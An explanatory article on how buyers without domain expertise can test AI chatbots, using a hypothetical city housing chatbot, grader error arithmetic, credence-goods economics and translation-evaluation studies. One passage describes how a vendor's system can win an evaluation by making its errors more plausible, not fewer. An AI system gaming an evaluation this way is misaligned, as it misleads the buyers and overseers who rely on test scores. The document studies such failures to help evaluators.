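# Acceptance testing of AI systems by buyers without domain expertise

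## What an acceptance test is, and why a buyer may be unable to grade it

An acceptance test is the check that a buyer runs on a system before paying for it, approving it or putting it to use. The practice is older than AI. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board, which certifies software testers, defines it as formal testing against user needs, requirements and business processes, which lets users, customers or another authorised body decide whether to accept a system. The decision has legal weight. In US federal purchasing, acceptance is the act by which an authorised official takes ownership of goods or approves services (Federal Acquisition Regulation, *46.101 Definitions*). Under *46.501 General*, accepting them also means acknowledging that they meet the contract's quality requirements. A buyer who relies on a bad test may therefore be acknowledging quality that the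 system doesn't have.

When the product is an AI system that answers questions, the buyer's own staff often judge the answers. Even careful staff may be unable to do this.

### From questions to a decision

Suppose a city wants a chatbot that tells tenants and landlords what the local housing rules require. The city chooses 100 test questions, perhaps from letters that its housing office received last year. The chatbot answers them, and a grader, who may be a person or a program, marks each answer right or wrong. The share marked right is the chatbot's measured accuracy. The city accepts the chatbot if this share meets the threshold in the contract, here 90%, and rejects it otherwise.

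Some difficulties in this procedure have nothing to do with the grader. One is choosing the questions. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) report in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that there is no widely accepted standard for deciding when a set of tests for an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) is thorough enough, and that practitioners fall back on deciding project by project. Another difficulty is chance. A language model, the kind of AI behind most chatbots, can give different answers to the same question, so an unchanged system may pass a test in one run and fail it in the next. Even with a flawless grader, a city that ran its 100 questions once and counted 91 passes would not know whether the questions were thorough enough or whether a second run would give the same count.

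### Why the answers are hard to grade

The chatbot can be compared with ordinary software that the same city might buy, such as a calculator for permitted rent increases. If the rent is 1,200 and the cap is 3%, the program should return 1,236. Anyone can check that, and the result will be the same every time.

In software engineering, an "oracle" is whatever a tester uses to judge whether a program behaved correctly. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the "test oracle problem" as the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour. It notes that a human has to decide when no automatic oracle exists. Arithmetic is the oracle for the rent calculator, but the chatbot usually has no equivalent, for two reasons.

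First, a question may have many acceptable answers. If a tenant asks what to do about a landlord who has kept a deposit for five weeks, one good answer might start with a written demand and another with the city's mediation office. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) notes that one input can have several valid outputs, which undermines any check that compares the answer word for word with an expected text. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that acceptable outputs can differ in style, structure and level of detail. Huo and colleagues observe that what counts as acceptable may also depend on who is asking. A landlord's lawyer and a first-time tenant, for example, might need different replies to the same question.

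Second, a wrong answer can read as well as a right one. Suppose the city's ordinance gives landlords 30 days to return a deposit. If a reply says 60 days, in the same helpful tone and with the same advice about small-claims court, the number is the only sign of the error. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, warns that language models can produce wrong answers that sound completely confident, and that human labellers may not agree on what a correct answer looks like. Experts may disagree too, though a housing lawyer would probably recognize right away that 60 days is wrong.

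Terragni's preferred way around the problem is metamorphic testing, a technique from 1998 that requires no knowledge of the right answer. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks whether it does. The city could word the deposit question in two ways. If the chatbot answers 30 days to one and 60 to the other, at least one answer is wrong, and a clerk who has never read the ordinance can see that. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 tests of this kind on three language models, and on average 18% of them signalled a failure. When the group checked 937 of the apparent failures by hand, only around 62% were real. The larger limitation for a buyer without expertise is that the method detects only inconsistency, so a chatbot that gives the same wrong answer every time will pass.

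### Who grades, and what they know

A domain expert is qualified in the subject of the answers, as a physician or a lawyer is, while a technical expert knows the system itself. The city's IT department can establish whether the chatbot stays online, responds quickly and keeps tenants' data private, and its engineers may know a lot about how language models fail. That doesn't qualify them to judge whether the chatbot is right about how long a landlord may hold a deposit. The housing lawyer can judge that, even if she knows nothing about software.

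In conventional acceptance testing the gap matters less, because the buyer's staff generally know the subject better than the vendor does. In ISTQB's training scheme, *Certified Tester Acceptance Testing*, business analysts and product owners help design the tests, and professional testers help define the acceptance criteria. This works well for a payroll system, because the payroll office knows what a correct payslip looks like. But when an organisation buys an AI system to supply knowledge it lacks, the more it needs the system, the less able it is to test it.

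The city could choose from several graders. Its own staff know local practice, but a housing officer who is a domain expert on permits may be a layperson on evictions. End users, in this case tenants, can say whether an answer is clear and deals with their problem, but they are asking because they do not know the rule. The vendor knows the system best, but it gets paid if the system passes. An outside consultant has less of a stake in the result, but a consultant in AI may not know housing law. The city could also use an AI judge, a language model that grades another system's answers. This is cheap and fast, but the judge may make the same mistakes as the chatbot.

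A non-expert grader can also use a domain expert's knowledge in written form, as an answer key or a rubric. An answer key is a set of correct answers, prepared in advance, that the grader compares with the system's answers. A rubric is a list of points that an answer must contain or avoid, such as "says 30 days" or "does not tell the tenant to stop paying rent". Someone qualified still has to write the key or rubric, and the grader still has to recognise a point when the chatbot puts it in other words.

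### Credence goods

Economists have studied this kind of purchase for half a century, mostly using car repairs and surgery as examples. Buyers can judge some goods by inspecting them, such as clothes, and others by using them, such as wine. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added a third category, credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after use. A motorist whose car runs again does not know whether it needed the new part. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) restates the original argument that sellers in a competitive market keep prescribing more than the customer needs because they have expertise the customer lacks and because it is cheaper to buy the diagnosis and the repair from the same seller.

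A seller can oversell by providing more than the customer needs, but it can also provide too little or charge for something it did not provide. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) models all three problems. Which of them occurs depends largely on two protections. Under liability, the seller must provide a service good enough to solve the problem. Under verifiability, the customer can observe and prove which service the seller delivered, without necessarily knowing whether it was the right one. If either protection holds, along with some further conditions about customers and the cost of second opinions, sellers set prices that make honesty pay. If both are missing, the seller's best course is to provide the cheap service and charge for the expensive one. Buyers foresee this, so they pay no more than the cheap service is worth to them, or they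 stay away and the market collapses.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses a version of the model with simple numbers. Half of all customers have a big problem and half have a small one, but customers do not know which they have. A solution is worth 10 to the customer. The thorough treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while the basic one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. A customer who walks away keeps 1.6. If sellers treated everyone correctly, the average cost would be 4 and the average gain would be 6. With neither protection, the seller always gives the basic treatment, which leaves every big problem unsolved. Because it works half the time, it is worth 5 on average. Prices come in whole units, so customers will pay 3 (leaving them 2) but not 4 (leaving them 1, less than they get by walking away). Competition pushes the price down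 to 3, and the seller makes 1. The average gain is therefore 3, half of what honest treatment would have produced.

In the city's case, the basic treatment might be a general-purpose chatbot with the city's logo on it, and the thorough treatment might be a chatbot whose source material housing lawyers have checked line by line. A liability clause would make the vendor pay for wrong answers. Verifiability would let the city prove that the lawyers did the work. According to the theory, without either, the vendor would have little reason to hire the lawyers, and the city would have little reason to pay enough to cover their fees.

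The theory of credence goods fits the city's case imperfectly. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that economists use two definitions. In the first, which their own work follows, customers do not know what they need but can observe how well off they are afterwards, as when a motorist sees whether a repaired car runs. In the second, customers know what they want but cannot see whether they got it, as with organic food. The city's position is closer to the second. It wants correct answers, but a tenant who loses a deposit after bad advice may never connect the two events, let alone report them. The city can therefore miss too little quality, the one kind of cheating a motorist would notice. The models also assume that the seller knows the truth and conceals it, whereas a chatbot vendor may know no better than the city whether the answer about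 deposits is right. Even without fraud, the buyer can end up with a poor product simply because accuracy costs money and the buyer cannot see it.

Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory in a laboratory market with 936 participants, switching liability, verifiability, reputation and competition on and off. Liability made a large difference. Verifiability had at best a minor effect, although the theory predicted that it would work too, and reputation did little. Competition between sellers lowered prices and increased trade but did not make the market more efficient when sellers were free to provide too little. This suggests that a buyer of AI benefits more from a contract that makes the vendor pay for errors than from a wider choice of vendors. But the buyer can enforce such a contract only if somebody notices that an answer is wrong, which still requires a competent grader.

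Dulleck and Kerschbamer remark that a customer who knows enough to make the diagnosis himself may face no credence-goods problem at all. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Partial knowledge may not help in the same way. *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (2023) reports a field experiment in which customers who had a rough idea of what was wrong and told the seller paid more on average than those who did not. Consulting online ratings, however, helped customers find sellers who did good work at reasonable prices. Repair shops differ greatly from software contracts, but the result is a reason not to assume that a buyer's protection grows in proportion to his knowledge.

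### Three ways to count a grader's mistakes

A grader can make two kinds of error, which the software-testing teacher Cem Kaner calls misses and false alarms in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*. A miss occurs when the tester believes that a program passed although it did something wrong, and a false alarm occurs when the tester fails a program that behaved properly. When the grader is judging a single answer, a miss is a false pass, which is an answer that the grader passed but a domain expert would fail.

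Three common-sense measures of how bad the false passes are can give very different impressions of the same test. The miss rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader passes. The false-pass share is the share of passed answers that are wrong. Wrong acceptance concerns the whole purchase, and means approving a system that would have failed the same test if an expert had graded it.

Suppose three vendors compete for the city's contract, and the same clerk grades 100 answers from each. The clerk passes every right answer and 60% of the wrong ones, so the miss rate is 60% for all three vendors. The acceptance threshold is 90%.

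| Chatbot | Right answers | Wrong answers | Wrong answers passed | Measured accuracy | False-pass share | City's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 5 | 3 | 98% | 3% | Accepts, as an expert would |
| B | 80 | 20 | 12 | 92% | 13% | Accepts wrongly |
| C | 60 | 40 | 24 | 84% | 29% | Rejects, as an expert would |

The clerk is equally poor at spotting errors in all three cases. This hardly matters for chatbot A, which makes few errors. Chatbot C has the highest false-pass share, but the city still correctly rejects it because even a lenient grader finds enough wrong answers. The city wrongly accepts only chatbot B. A wrong acceptance is still possible with a good grader. If a fourth chatbot gave 89 right answers and a much better clerk passed just one of the 11 wrong ones, measured accuracy would be exactly 90% and the city would accept a system that an expert would have rejected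 by a single answer.

The miss rate describes the grader. The false-pass share matters to someone who relies on the approved answers, such as a city that wants to publish them as an FAQ. Wrong acceptance is the buyer's own concern, and it depends on the threshold and the system's quality as well as on the grader.

The city cannot work out any of the three from its own records. For chatbot B, these list 92 passes and 8 failures but don't identify the 12 passes that are false. To find those, a domain expert has to grade the same answers again. A re-audit, an independent second check of a reported evaluation, can supply the missing figures if the people doing it know the subject and can see the original answers.

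## What a grader's mistakes do to the result

The clerk who graded the three chatbots passed every right answer. Real graders also fail some right answers, perhaps because the wording is unfamiliar or because they remember an older version of the rule. These false alarms lower the score while false passes raise it, and the city sees only the net result. If the city knew how often its clerk made each mistake, it could predict any chatbot's score from its true accuracy, or work back from the score to the true accuracy.

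### The four outcomes

Suppose the city asks a chatbot 1,000 questions and it answers 85% of them correctly. The clerk passes 98% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 833 | 75 | 908 |
| Failed | 17 | 75 | 92 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Measured accuracy is 90.8%, almost six points above the truth. Of the 908 passed answers, 75 are wrong, so the false-pass share is 8.3%.

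The same arithmetic works for any grader and any system. Let *a* be the true accuracy, *c* the chance that the grader passes a right answer, and *m* the miss rate. Measured accuracy, *q*, is then

*q* = *a*·*c* + (1 − *a*)·*m*

The first term counts the right answers that the grader passes, and the second counts the false passes. Here their sum is 0.85 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.833 + 0.075 = 0.908. Dividing the second term by *q* gives the false-pass share.

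Epidemiologists use the same formula for screening tests, which wrongly classify some sick people as healthy and some healthy people as sick. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula in medical terms. If passing an answer corresponds to a positive test, *c* is the test's sensitivity and 1 − *m* is its specificity.

The score can also come out too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that there is a tipping point, which in the notation used here is *m* / (*m* + 1 − *c*). Systems less accurate than this score too high, while more accurate ones score too low because they give the grader few wrong answers to pass and many right ones to fail. For the city's clerk the tipping point is 0.50 / 0.52, or about 96%, so the clerk will score nearly any chatbot the city is likely to be offered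 too high. The paper's example is a grader that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. Its tipping point is 75%, and a system that was 95% accurate would score about 87%.

### How often a poor system gets through

A score that is six points too high does harm only if it changes the decision. On the city's test, a chatbot needs 90 passes out of 100. Even with perfect grading, a chatbot with a true accuracy of 85% will sometimes reach 90 by getting lucky with the questions. If the questions are independent draws from a large pool, the chance of this is about 10%, calculated from the binomial distribution. When the clerk grades, the chance of reaching 90 rises to about 69%.

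| True accuracy | Average score from the clerk | Chance of acceptance, perfect grading | Chance of acceptance, clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88.4% | under 1% | 38% |
| 85% | 90.8% | 10% | 69% |
| 90% | 93.2% | 58% | 92% |
| 95% | 95.6% | 99% | over 99% |

The usual remedy for bad luck is a longer test, which works when grading is perfect. If the city asks 1,000 questions and requires 900 passes, a perfect grader would give the 85% chatbot almost no chance of acceptance. With the clerk grading, the longer test raises that chance from 69% to about 82%, because more questions bring the score closer to its long-run average, which is above the threshold for this clerk. A buyer who spends its whole testing budget on extra questions may therefore only become more confident in an inaccurate score.

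Manufacturers faced this problem long before anyone sold chatbots. In acceptance sampling, a buyer inspects a random sample from a delivery and accepts the whole lot if the sample contains no more than a set number of defective items. A sampling plan's operating characteristic curve plots the chance of acceptance against the quality of the lot. The table above gives four points on each of two such curves.

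In 1973, Collins, Case and Bennett published an analysis of inspection error in sampling plans of this kind. *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors*, a 1974 Virginia Tech dissertation, says the traditional assumption of error-free inspection simplifies the computations but ignores considerable evidence that most inspection is error prone. The main international standard for these plans, ISO 2859, still assumes error-free inspection, as Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini note in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (2025).

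Their formula for a single inspector is the one above, written in terms of defects. The apparent defect rate counts both the defects the inspector catches and the good items the inspector rejects by mistake. According to Maisano and colleagues, researchers have long recognised that such errors flatten the curve, so the plan separates good lots from bad ones less sharply.

Raising the threshold would remove much of the clerk's leniency, but because of the flattening, the clerk would still be worse than an expert at telling a 90% chatbot from an 85% one. The clerk gives a 90% chatbot an average score of 93.2%, so a threshold of 93 passes out of 100 seems roughly equivalent to 90 under an expert. With that threshold, the clerk would accept the 90% chatbot 63% of the time, close to the expert's 58%, but would accept the 85% chatbot 29% of the time, compared with the expert's 10%. The city would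 also need to know *c* and *m* to choose 93.

### Would more graders help?

Makers of aircraft parts and luxury clothes sometimes have several people inspect the same item. Maisano and colleagues calculated the effect for a fashion house that receives lots of 15 garments, inspects three from each, and accepts a lot if at most one of the three is defective. Five fictitious inspectors of varying experience check the same garments without seeing each other's verdicts. If the majority decides, the curve stays close to the ideal one even when the inspectors make a moderate number of mistakes. If all five must approve a garment, the plan rejects far too many good lots unless the inspectors are very accurate.

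A buyer without expertise shouldn't copy the majority rule directly from this, because all five inspectors in the moderate scenario catch more than half of the defects. A majority vote improves on its members only when they are right more often than wrong. If three clerks each independently miss 50% of the wrong answers, their majority also misses 50%. If each misses 60%, the majority misses about 65%. A vote among such clerks still removes most of their false alarms, which raises the chatbot's score further.

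Requiring all three clerks to pass an answer works better here. The miss rate falls from 50% to 12.5%, though the share of right answers marked wrong rises from 2% to about 6%. The chatbot with 85% accuracy would score about 82%, so the city would usually reject it.

This calculation assumes that the clerks make their mistakes independently. Maisano and colleagues make the same assumption in their model but warn that it may not hold, because several inspectors may tend to misjudge the same type of flaw. The problem is probably worse for clerks who lack the relevant knowledge. If none of the three has read the ordinance, they are all likely to pass a reply that gives landlords 60 days to return a deposit. If they all miss exactly the same errors, the miss rate stays at 50% under either rule.

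### When the worse vendor wins

When a city compares two vendors with a lenient grader, the better vendor still scores higher on average if *c* and *m* are the same for both. But the gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by *c* − *m*, so with the city's clerk a true difference of 10 points becomes 4.8. Luck can reverse this smaller gap more easily.

However, the miss rate depends on the errors as well as on the clerk. Suppose vendor A's chatbot is right 88% of the time, and its errors are easy to spot because it contradicts itself or cites the wrong city. The clerk misses only 20% of them. Vendor B's chatbot is right 80% of the time, but its errors are well written and plausible, and the clerk misses 80% of them. For simplicity, assume the clerk passes every right answer.

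- Vendor A measures 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.904.
- Vendor B measures 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.96.

Vendor B wins by more than five points although it makes two-thirds more errors. The clerk fails about ten of every 100 answers from A and only four of every 100 from B. If the city published the passed answers, about 3% of A's and about 17% of B's would be wrong. A vendor can therefore raise its score by making its errors harder to notice, without correcting any of them.

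Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. Two AI judges graded answers by two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions from a standard benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge put it 12.7 points behind and the other put it 11.5 points behind, and both margins of error excluded a tie. The first judge's *c* − *m* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. In mathematics, where the two models were practically tied, the same judges put Gemma about four points behind. The city can't use these figures to estimate how uneven a human clerk would be, but they show that a grader can treat two systems differently enough to pick the wrong one, and that the usual margin of error doesn't reveal the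 mistake.

### Working back to the true accuracy

A buyer who knows *c* and *m* can turn the formula around:

*a* = (*q* − *m*) / (*c* − *m*)

For the city's clerk, this gives (0.908 − 0.50) / (0.98 − 0.50) = 0.408 / 0.48 = 0.85, which is the true accuracy. Rogan and Gladen (1978) published the correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. They showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease.

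AI researchers have recently started using this correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used a language model to classify 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not. It then corrected the totals with error rates from just 164 pairs. The correction is easy to apply but can fail in several ways.

The formula fails when *c* equals *m*, because its denominator is then zero. A grader who passes right and wrong answers equally often gives every system the same score. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic check approved all 100 test conversations in one batch, while people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The check failed a conversation only if the software hung, crashed or broke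 a hard-coded rule, so the quality of the replies did not affect the score. A score of 100% from such a check is compatible with any true accuracy, so no formula can recover the real figure.

The correction is also unreliable when *c* is only slightly larger than *m*, because dividing by *c* − *m* magnifies any error in the score. With the city's clerk, an error of one point in *q* becomes an error of about two points in *a*. If *c* − *m* were 0.1, it would become ten points.

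The formula sometimes gives an impossible accuracy. If the city assumes a miss rate of 50% and a chatbot scores 45%, the corrected accuracy is negative. If it assumes that the clerk passes 98% of right answers and a chatbot scores 99%, the corrected accuracy is 102%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that no true accuracy could produce such a score with those error rates, except by chance in a small sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets negative results to zero. This makes the number presentable, but a buyer who gets a negative result should also ask where the error rates came from.

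The error rates used in the correction were most often measured elsewhere, but they need to hold for the system under test. A miss rate measured on one vendor's answers may not hold for another's. Suppose the city had measured its clerk on a mixture of chatbots, found an average miss rate of 50%, and used it for vendors A and B. A's corrected accuracy would be (0.904 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 81%, and B's would be 92%. B's lead would double from 5.6 points to 11.2, although B is actually eight points less accurate than A.

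Fiedler saw the same thing in the biology comparison. Correcting both models with one set of error rates moved Gemma from 12.7 to 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Only a different method got the direction right. It starts from the model's accuracy on a sample with known right answers and uses the judge's other grades only as far as they add information. It put Gemma 15 points ahead, about three times the true gap.

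Even when the error rates apply, the buyer usually has to estimate them from a small sample. In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and cleared 31 of 32 uninfected women. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 32 uninfected women in the validation study, since one more or one fewer false positive among them would have changed the result a great deal.

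The method for calculating the margin of error also matters. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's original interval performs poorly, and that several common alternatives treat the error rates as exactly known. Lee and colleagues use a later version that includes the uncertainty about those rates. In one of their examples, the grader passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and measured accuracy is 30%. Getting the interval narrower than ten percentage points takes about 200 answers that a person has already graded correctly, even with unlimited test questions.

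### Having experts re-grade a sample

The city can estimate its staff's error rates from the test itself instead of borrowing them. In two-stage grading, the staff grade the whole test and experts then re-grade part of it. This takes far less of the experts' time than grading all of it.

Suppose the staff grade 400 answers and pass 363 of them. The score is 90.8%, just above the threshold. The city then asks housing lawyers to re-grade 60 of the passes, chosen at random, and all 37 of the fails. The lawyers find that 5 of the 60 passes are wrong and that 7 of the 37 fails are right. The rest is bookkeeping:

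1. If 5 in 60 passes are wrong, the 363 passes contain about 363 × 5/60 = 30 wrong answers and 333 right ones.
2. The 37 fails contain 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones.
3. The chatbot therefore gave about 340 right answers out of 400, so its accuracy is about 85%.
4. It gave about 60 wrong answers, of which the staff passed about 30, so the miss rate is about 50%.

The city learned from 97 expert grades that the chatbot probably fell five points short of the threshold and that city staff overlook about half of all errors.

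The uncertainty is large, though. Five wrong answers out of 60 is 8.3%, but a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) runs from 3.6% to 18.1%. The 363 passes could therefore contain from 13 to 66 wrong answers, which puts accuracy on these 400 questions between 76% and 89% and the miss rate between 30% and 69%. The accuracy range ends just below 90%, so the city can be fairly confident that the chatbot fell short of that mark, but it knows very little about how well its staff catch wrong answers. Estimates of miss rates from small samples are often this uncertain. In another batch from the coffee chatbot, Zhang and colleagues report that the automatic check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems, or 22%, with an interval from 6% to 55%.

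The city could also have ignored its staff's grades and asked the lawyers to grade 97 answers chosen at random from the 400. The interval for accuracy would have been about 14 points wide, compared with 13 under two-stage grading, so the staff's work adds almost nothing if the city only wants to know accuracy. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they compared AI judges' grades, corrected with a human-graded sample, with the same number of human grades alone. On a popular benchmark of chatbot replies, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise, but one was on an easier benchmark. Two-stage grading still helps the city because it identifies some of the errors and measures how accurately the staff grade, which is useful if they have to grade the next version of the chatbot.

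The lawyers should choose the 60 passes at random, because if the staff hand over the answers they felt unsure about, the sample will probably contain too many errors. The lawyers should also grade without seeing the staff's verdicts, since a lawyer who knows that a colleague has passed an answer may read it less critically.

### Why re-grading only the fails is not enough

A city with little money for experts might ask them to review only the answers that its staff marked as fails, since there are only 37 of these and the problems seem to be there. Vendors often ask for the same thing so they can contest unfair fails.

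After re-grading all 37 fails, the lawyers know that the staff caught 30 wrong answers. But they still can't work out the miss rate, because any wrong answers that the staff overlooked are among the passes.

| Wrong answers among the 363 passes | True accuracy | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.5% | 0% |
| 30 | 85% | 50% |
| 120 | 62.5% | 80% |

All three rows fit the re-graded fails equally well. Only a check of the passes can tell them apart.

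Re-grading only the fails can even make the score less accurate. The lawyers would restore the 7 right answers that the staff had failed, and the chatbot's score would rise from 90.8% to 92.5%. Each correction is justified, but together they move the score further from the true figure of about 85%, because nobody has corrected the wrong answers that the staff passed. If the vendor can appeal fails and nobody reviews the passes, appeals can only raise the score.

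The automatic check failed none of the 100 conversations in the coffee chatbot's batch, so there were no fails to re-grade. A buyer might take that as good news.

### When the experts disagree or make mistakes

All of these estimates treat the expert's grade as correct. Lee and colleagues do too, explicitly assuming that the human graders agree or have settled their differences by a fixed procedure. But housing lawyers misread answers like anyone else, and they may disagree about what the ordinance requires.

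A small number of random mistakes by the expert makes both the chatbot and the clerk look considerably worse than they are. If a lawyer re-grades the 1,000 answers in the first table and gets 5% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones mixed up, she marks about 43 right answers as wrong but only about 8 wrong answers as right, because far more of the answers are right. She would put the chatbot's accuracy at 81.5% when it is really 85%. The clerk had passed nearly all of the 43 right answers that she rejected, and these now count as the clerk's misses. The clerk's estimated miss rate rises from 50% to 61%, and the estimated false-pass share rises from 8.3% to 12.4%.

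Mistakes that the expert shares with the clerk have the opposite effect. Suppose 25 of the 75 wrong answers that the clerk passed are plausible enough to fool the lawyer too, and she grades everything else correctly. She would put the chatbot's accuracy at 87.5%, the clerk's miss rate at 40% and the false-pass share at 5.5%, all of which are too favourable. Shared mistakes are more worrying for a buyer because nothing in the results would look odd. They also seem more likely when the expert is in a hurry or working slightly outside her specialty.

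Two-stage grading magnifies such mistakes, because each of the 60 re-graded passes stands for about six answers in the full test. If the lawyers had found 6 wrong passes instead of 5, the estimated accuracy would have dropped from 85% to 83%, and the miss rate would have risen from 50% to 55%. If two lawyers agree that 5 of the 60 are wrong but disagree about 3 more, the chatbot's accuracy is 85% or 80%, and the staff's miss rate is 50% or 62%, depending on whose view the city adopts. That range adds to the sampling uncertainty, and it wouldn't shrink if the lawyers re-graded more answers and kept disagreeing at the same rate.

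A second expert is still useful because disagreement reveals a problem, though it does not show which grader is right. When both grade the same answers, there are four possible outcomes: both pass an answer, both fail it, or they disagree in one of two ways. Once the total is fixed, the counts of these outcomes provide three independent numbers. The city wants to know five, the chatbot's accuracy and two error rates for each grader, so many different combinations fit the same counts. A third expert would supply enough numbers if all three made their mistakes independently, but that is least likely when wrong answers are plausible.

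Whether an acceptance is wrong also depends on the expert, because it is defined by the result an expert would have reached. Suppose two lawyers grade 100 answers. They agree that 88 are right and 7 are wrong, but they differ on 5 answers in which the chatbot tells landlords to return the deposit "promptly" without mentioning the 30-day deadline. The stricter lawyer gives the chatbot 88 and rejects it, while the more lenient one gives it 93 and accepts it. The city can settle this by deciding before the test whether an answer has to state the deadline. If it waits until it has the scores, choosing the rule will also mean choosing whether the chatbot passes.

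## Experiments with expert and non-expert graders

The clerk who overlooks half of all wrong answers is a hypothetical example. To measure a real grader's miss rate, researchers need a set of answers, a reliable record of which ones are wrong, and the grader's verdict on each. To find out whether expertise matters, they also need graders with different levels of it to judge the same answers. Few experiments have all of this. Many record only which of two answers people prefer, or how closely lay ratings follow expert ones, and neither is enough to calculate a miss rate.

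### The dispute over human parity in translation

Researchers in machine translation faced this problem before chatbots were common. Professional translators are the experts in that field, but they are expensive, so researchers often relied on crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. Bilingual crowd workers had scored single sentences, shown in random order, from 0 to 100, and their scores for the system did not differ significantly from their scores for a professional translation.

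*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison with Microsoft's published data. The graders were two professional Chinese-to-English translators and three language technology researchers, who were native Chinese speakers with advanced English but no translation qualifications. For each Chinese sentence, shown with the sentences before and after it, they ranked the human translation, Microsoft's and one from Google Translate. In scores calculated from these rankings, the professionals put the human translation 1.05 points ahead of Microsoft's on articles originally written in Chinese. The researchers put it only 0.38 points ahead, a lead that was not statistically significant.

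The researchers who ranked the translations knew both languages and understood how translation software works, but their rankings alone would not have overturned the claim of parity with human translation. Toral and colleagues think people without training in translation disregard subtle differences. They cite an earlier project in 11 languages where crowd workers gave machine translations higher marks than professionals did and made very few corrections.

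However, the graders were only one of the changes from Microsoft's test. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) reports the results from the same five graders alongside further experiments, so the two papers are not independent evidence about expertise. Together, though, they let us examine each change separately.

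| Change in the test | Who graded | Result before the change | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translators instead of researchers | Three researchers, then two professionals | Human ahead by 0.38 (not significant) | Human ahead by 1.05 |
| Text originally written in Chinese instead of English | All five | Machine ahead by 0.29 (not significant) | Human ahead by 0.74 |
| Whole articles instead of single sentences | Other professional translators | 41% preferred the human, 50% the machine (not significant) | 52% preferred the human, 37% the machine |

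The second row shows the effect of the test material. Half of the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test were translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler than original text and so easier for a machine to translate. Switching to original Chinese moved the gap by about one point, compared with 0.67 for switching graders. The scores are only a rough guide to the size of each effect, but the easy sentences probably contributed at least as much to the parity claim as the lenient graders did. A city could make the same mistake by testing its chatbot on simply worded questions from an official leaflet rather than on letters from tenants.

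The third row shows that expertise is not enough if the grader sees too little context. When professional translators compared isolated sentences for accuracy of meaning, they had no significant preference between the human and machine translations, but they preferred the human translation when they could read whole articles. In one article, Microsoft's system called the same event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A grader who sees only the second sentence may have little reason to object to it. A housing lawyer who sees the chatbot's reply but not the tenant's letter would have a similar problem.

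None of these comparisons gives a miss rate, because the graders chose between translations and did not mark them right or wrong. One author, a bilingual speaker, did check translations of 150 sentences for errors without knowing who had translated them, and found at least one error in 118 of the machine's sentences and 81 of the professional translator's. Nobody checked how many of these errors the other graders would have caught.

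Professional translators do not always find human translation better than machine translation. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (Fischer and Läubli, 2020), ten in-house translators at an insurance company reviewed documents in which half the segments came from professional translators and half from a system trained partly on insurance texts. The graders believed that a machine had translated everything. They flagged wrong terms, omissions and typographical errors at similar rates in both halves, and none of the differences was significant. In German-to-French, for example, they flagged wrong terms in 27 of 237 human segments and 39 of 238 machine segments. However, they corrected the machine's segments more often in two of the three language pairs.

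The specialised system may really have been close to the professionals in these respects, or the graders may have missed some errors. They had 90 minutes for 150 segments, or 36 seconds each, and three of them did not finish. Without an independent list of the errors, the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Graders with different expertise look for different things

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people to write criteria for judging a language model's answers. The lay people had all previously received help from a dietitian or tutor. Each participant wrote criteria for three tasks in one subject, first after reading only the instructions to the model and again after reading three answers.

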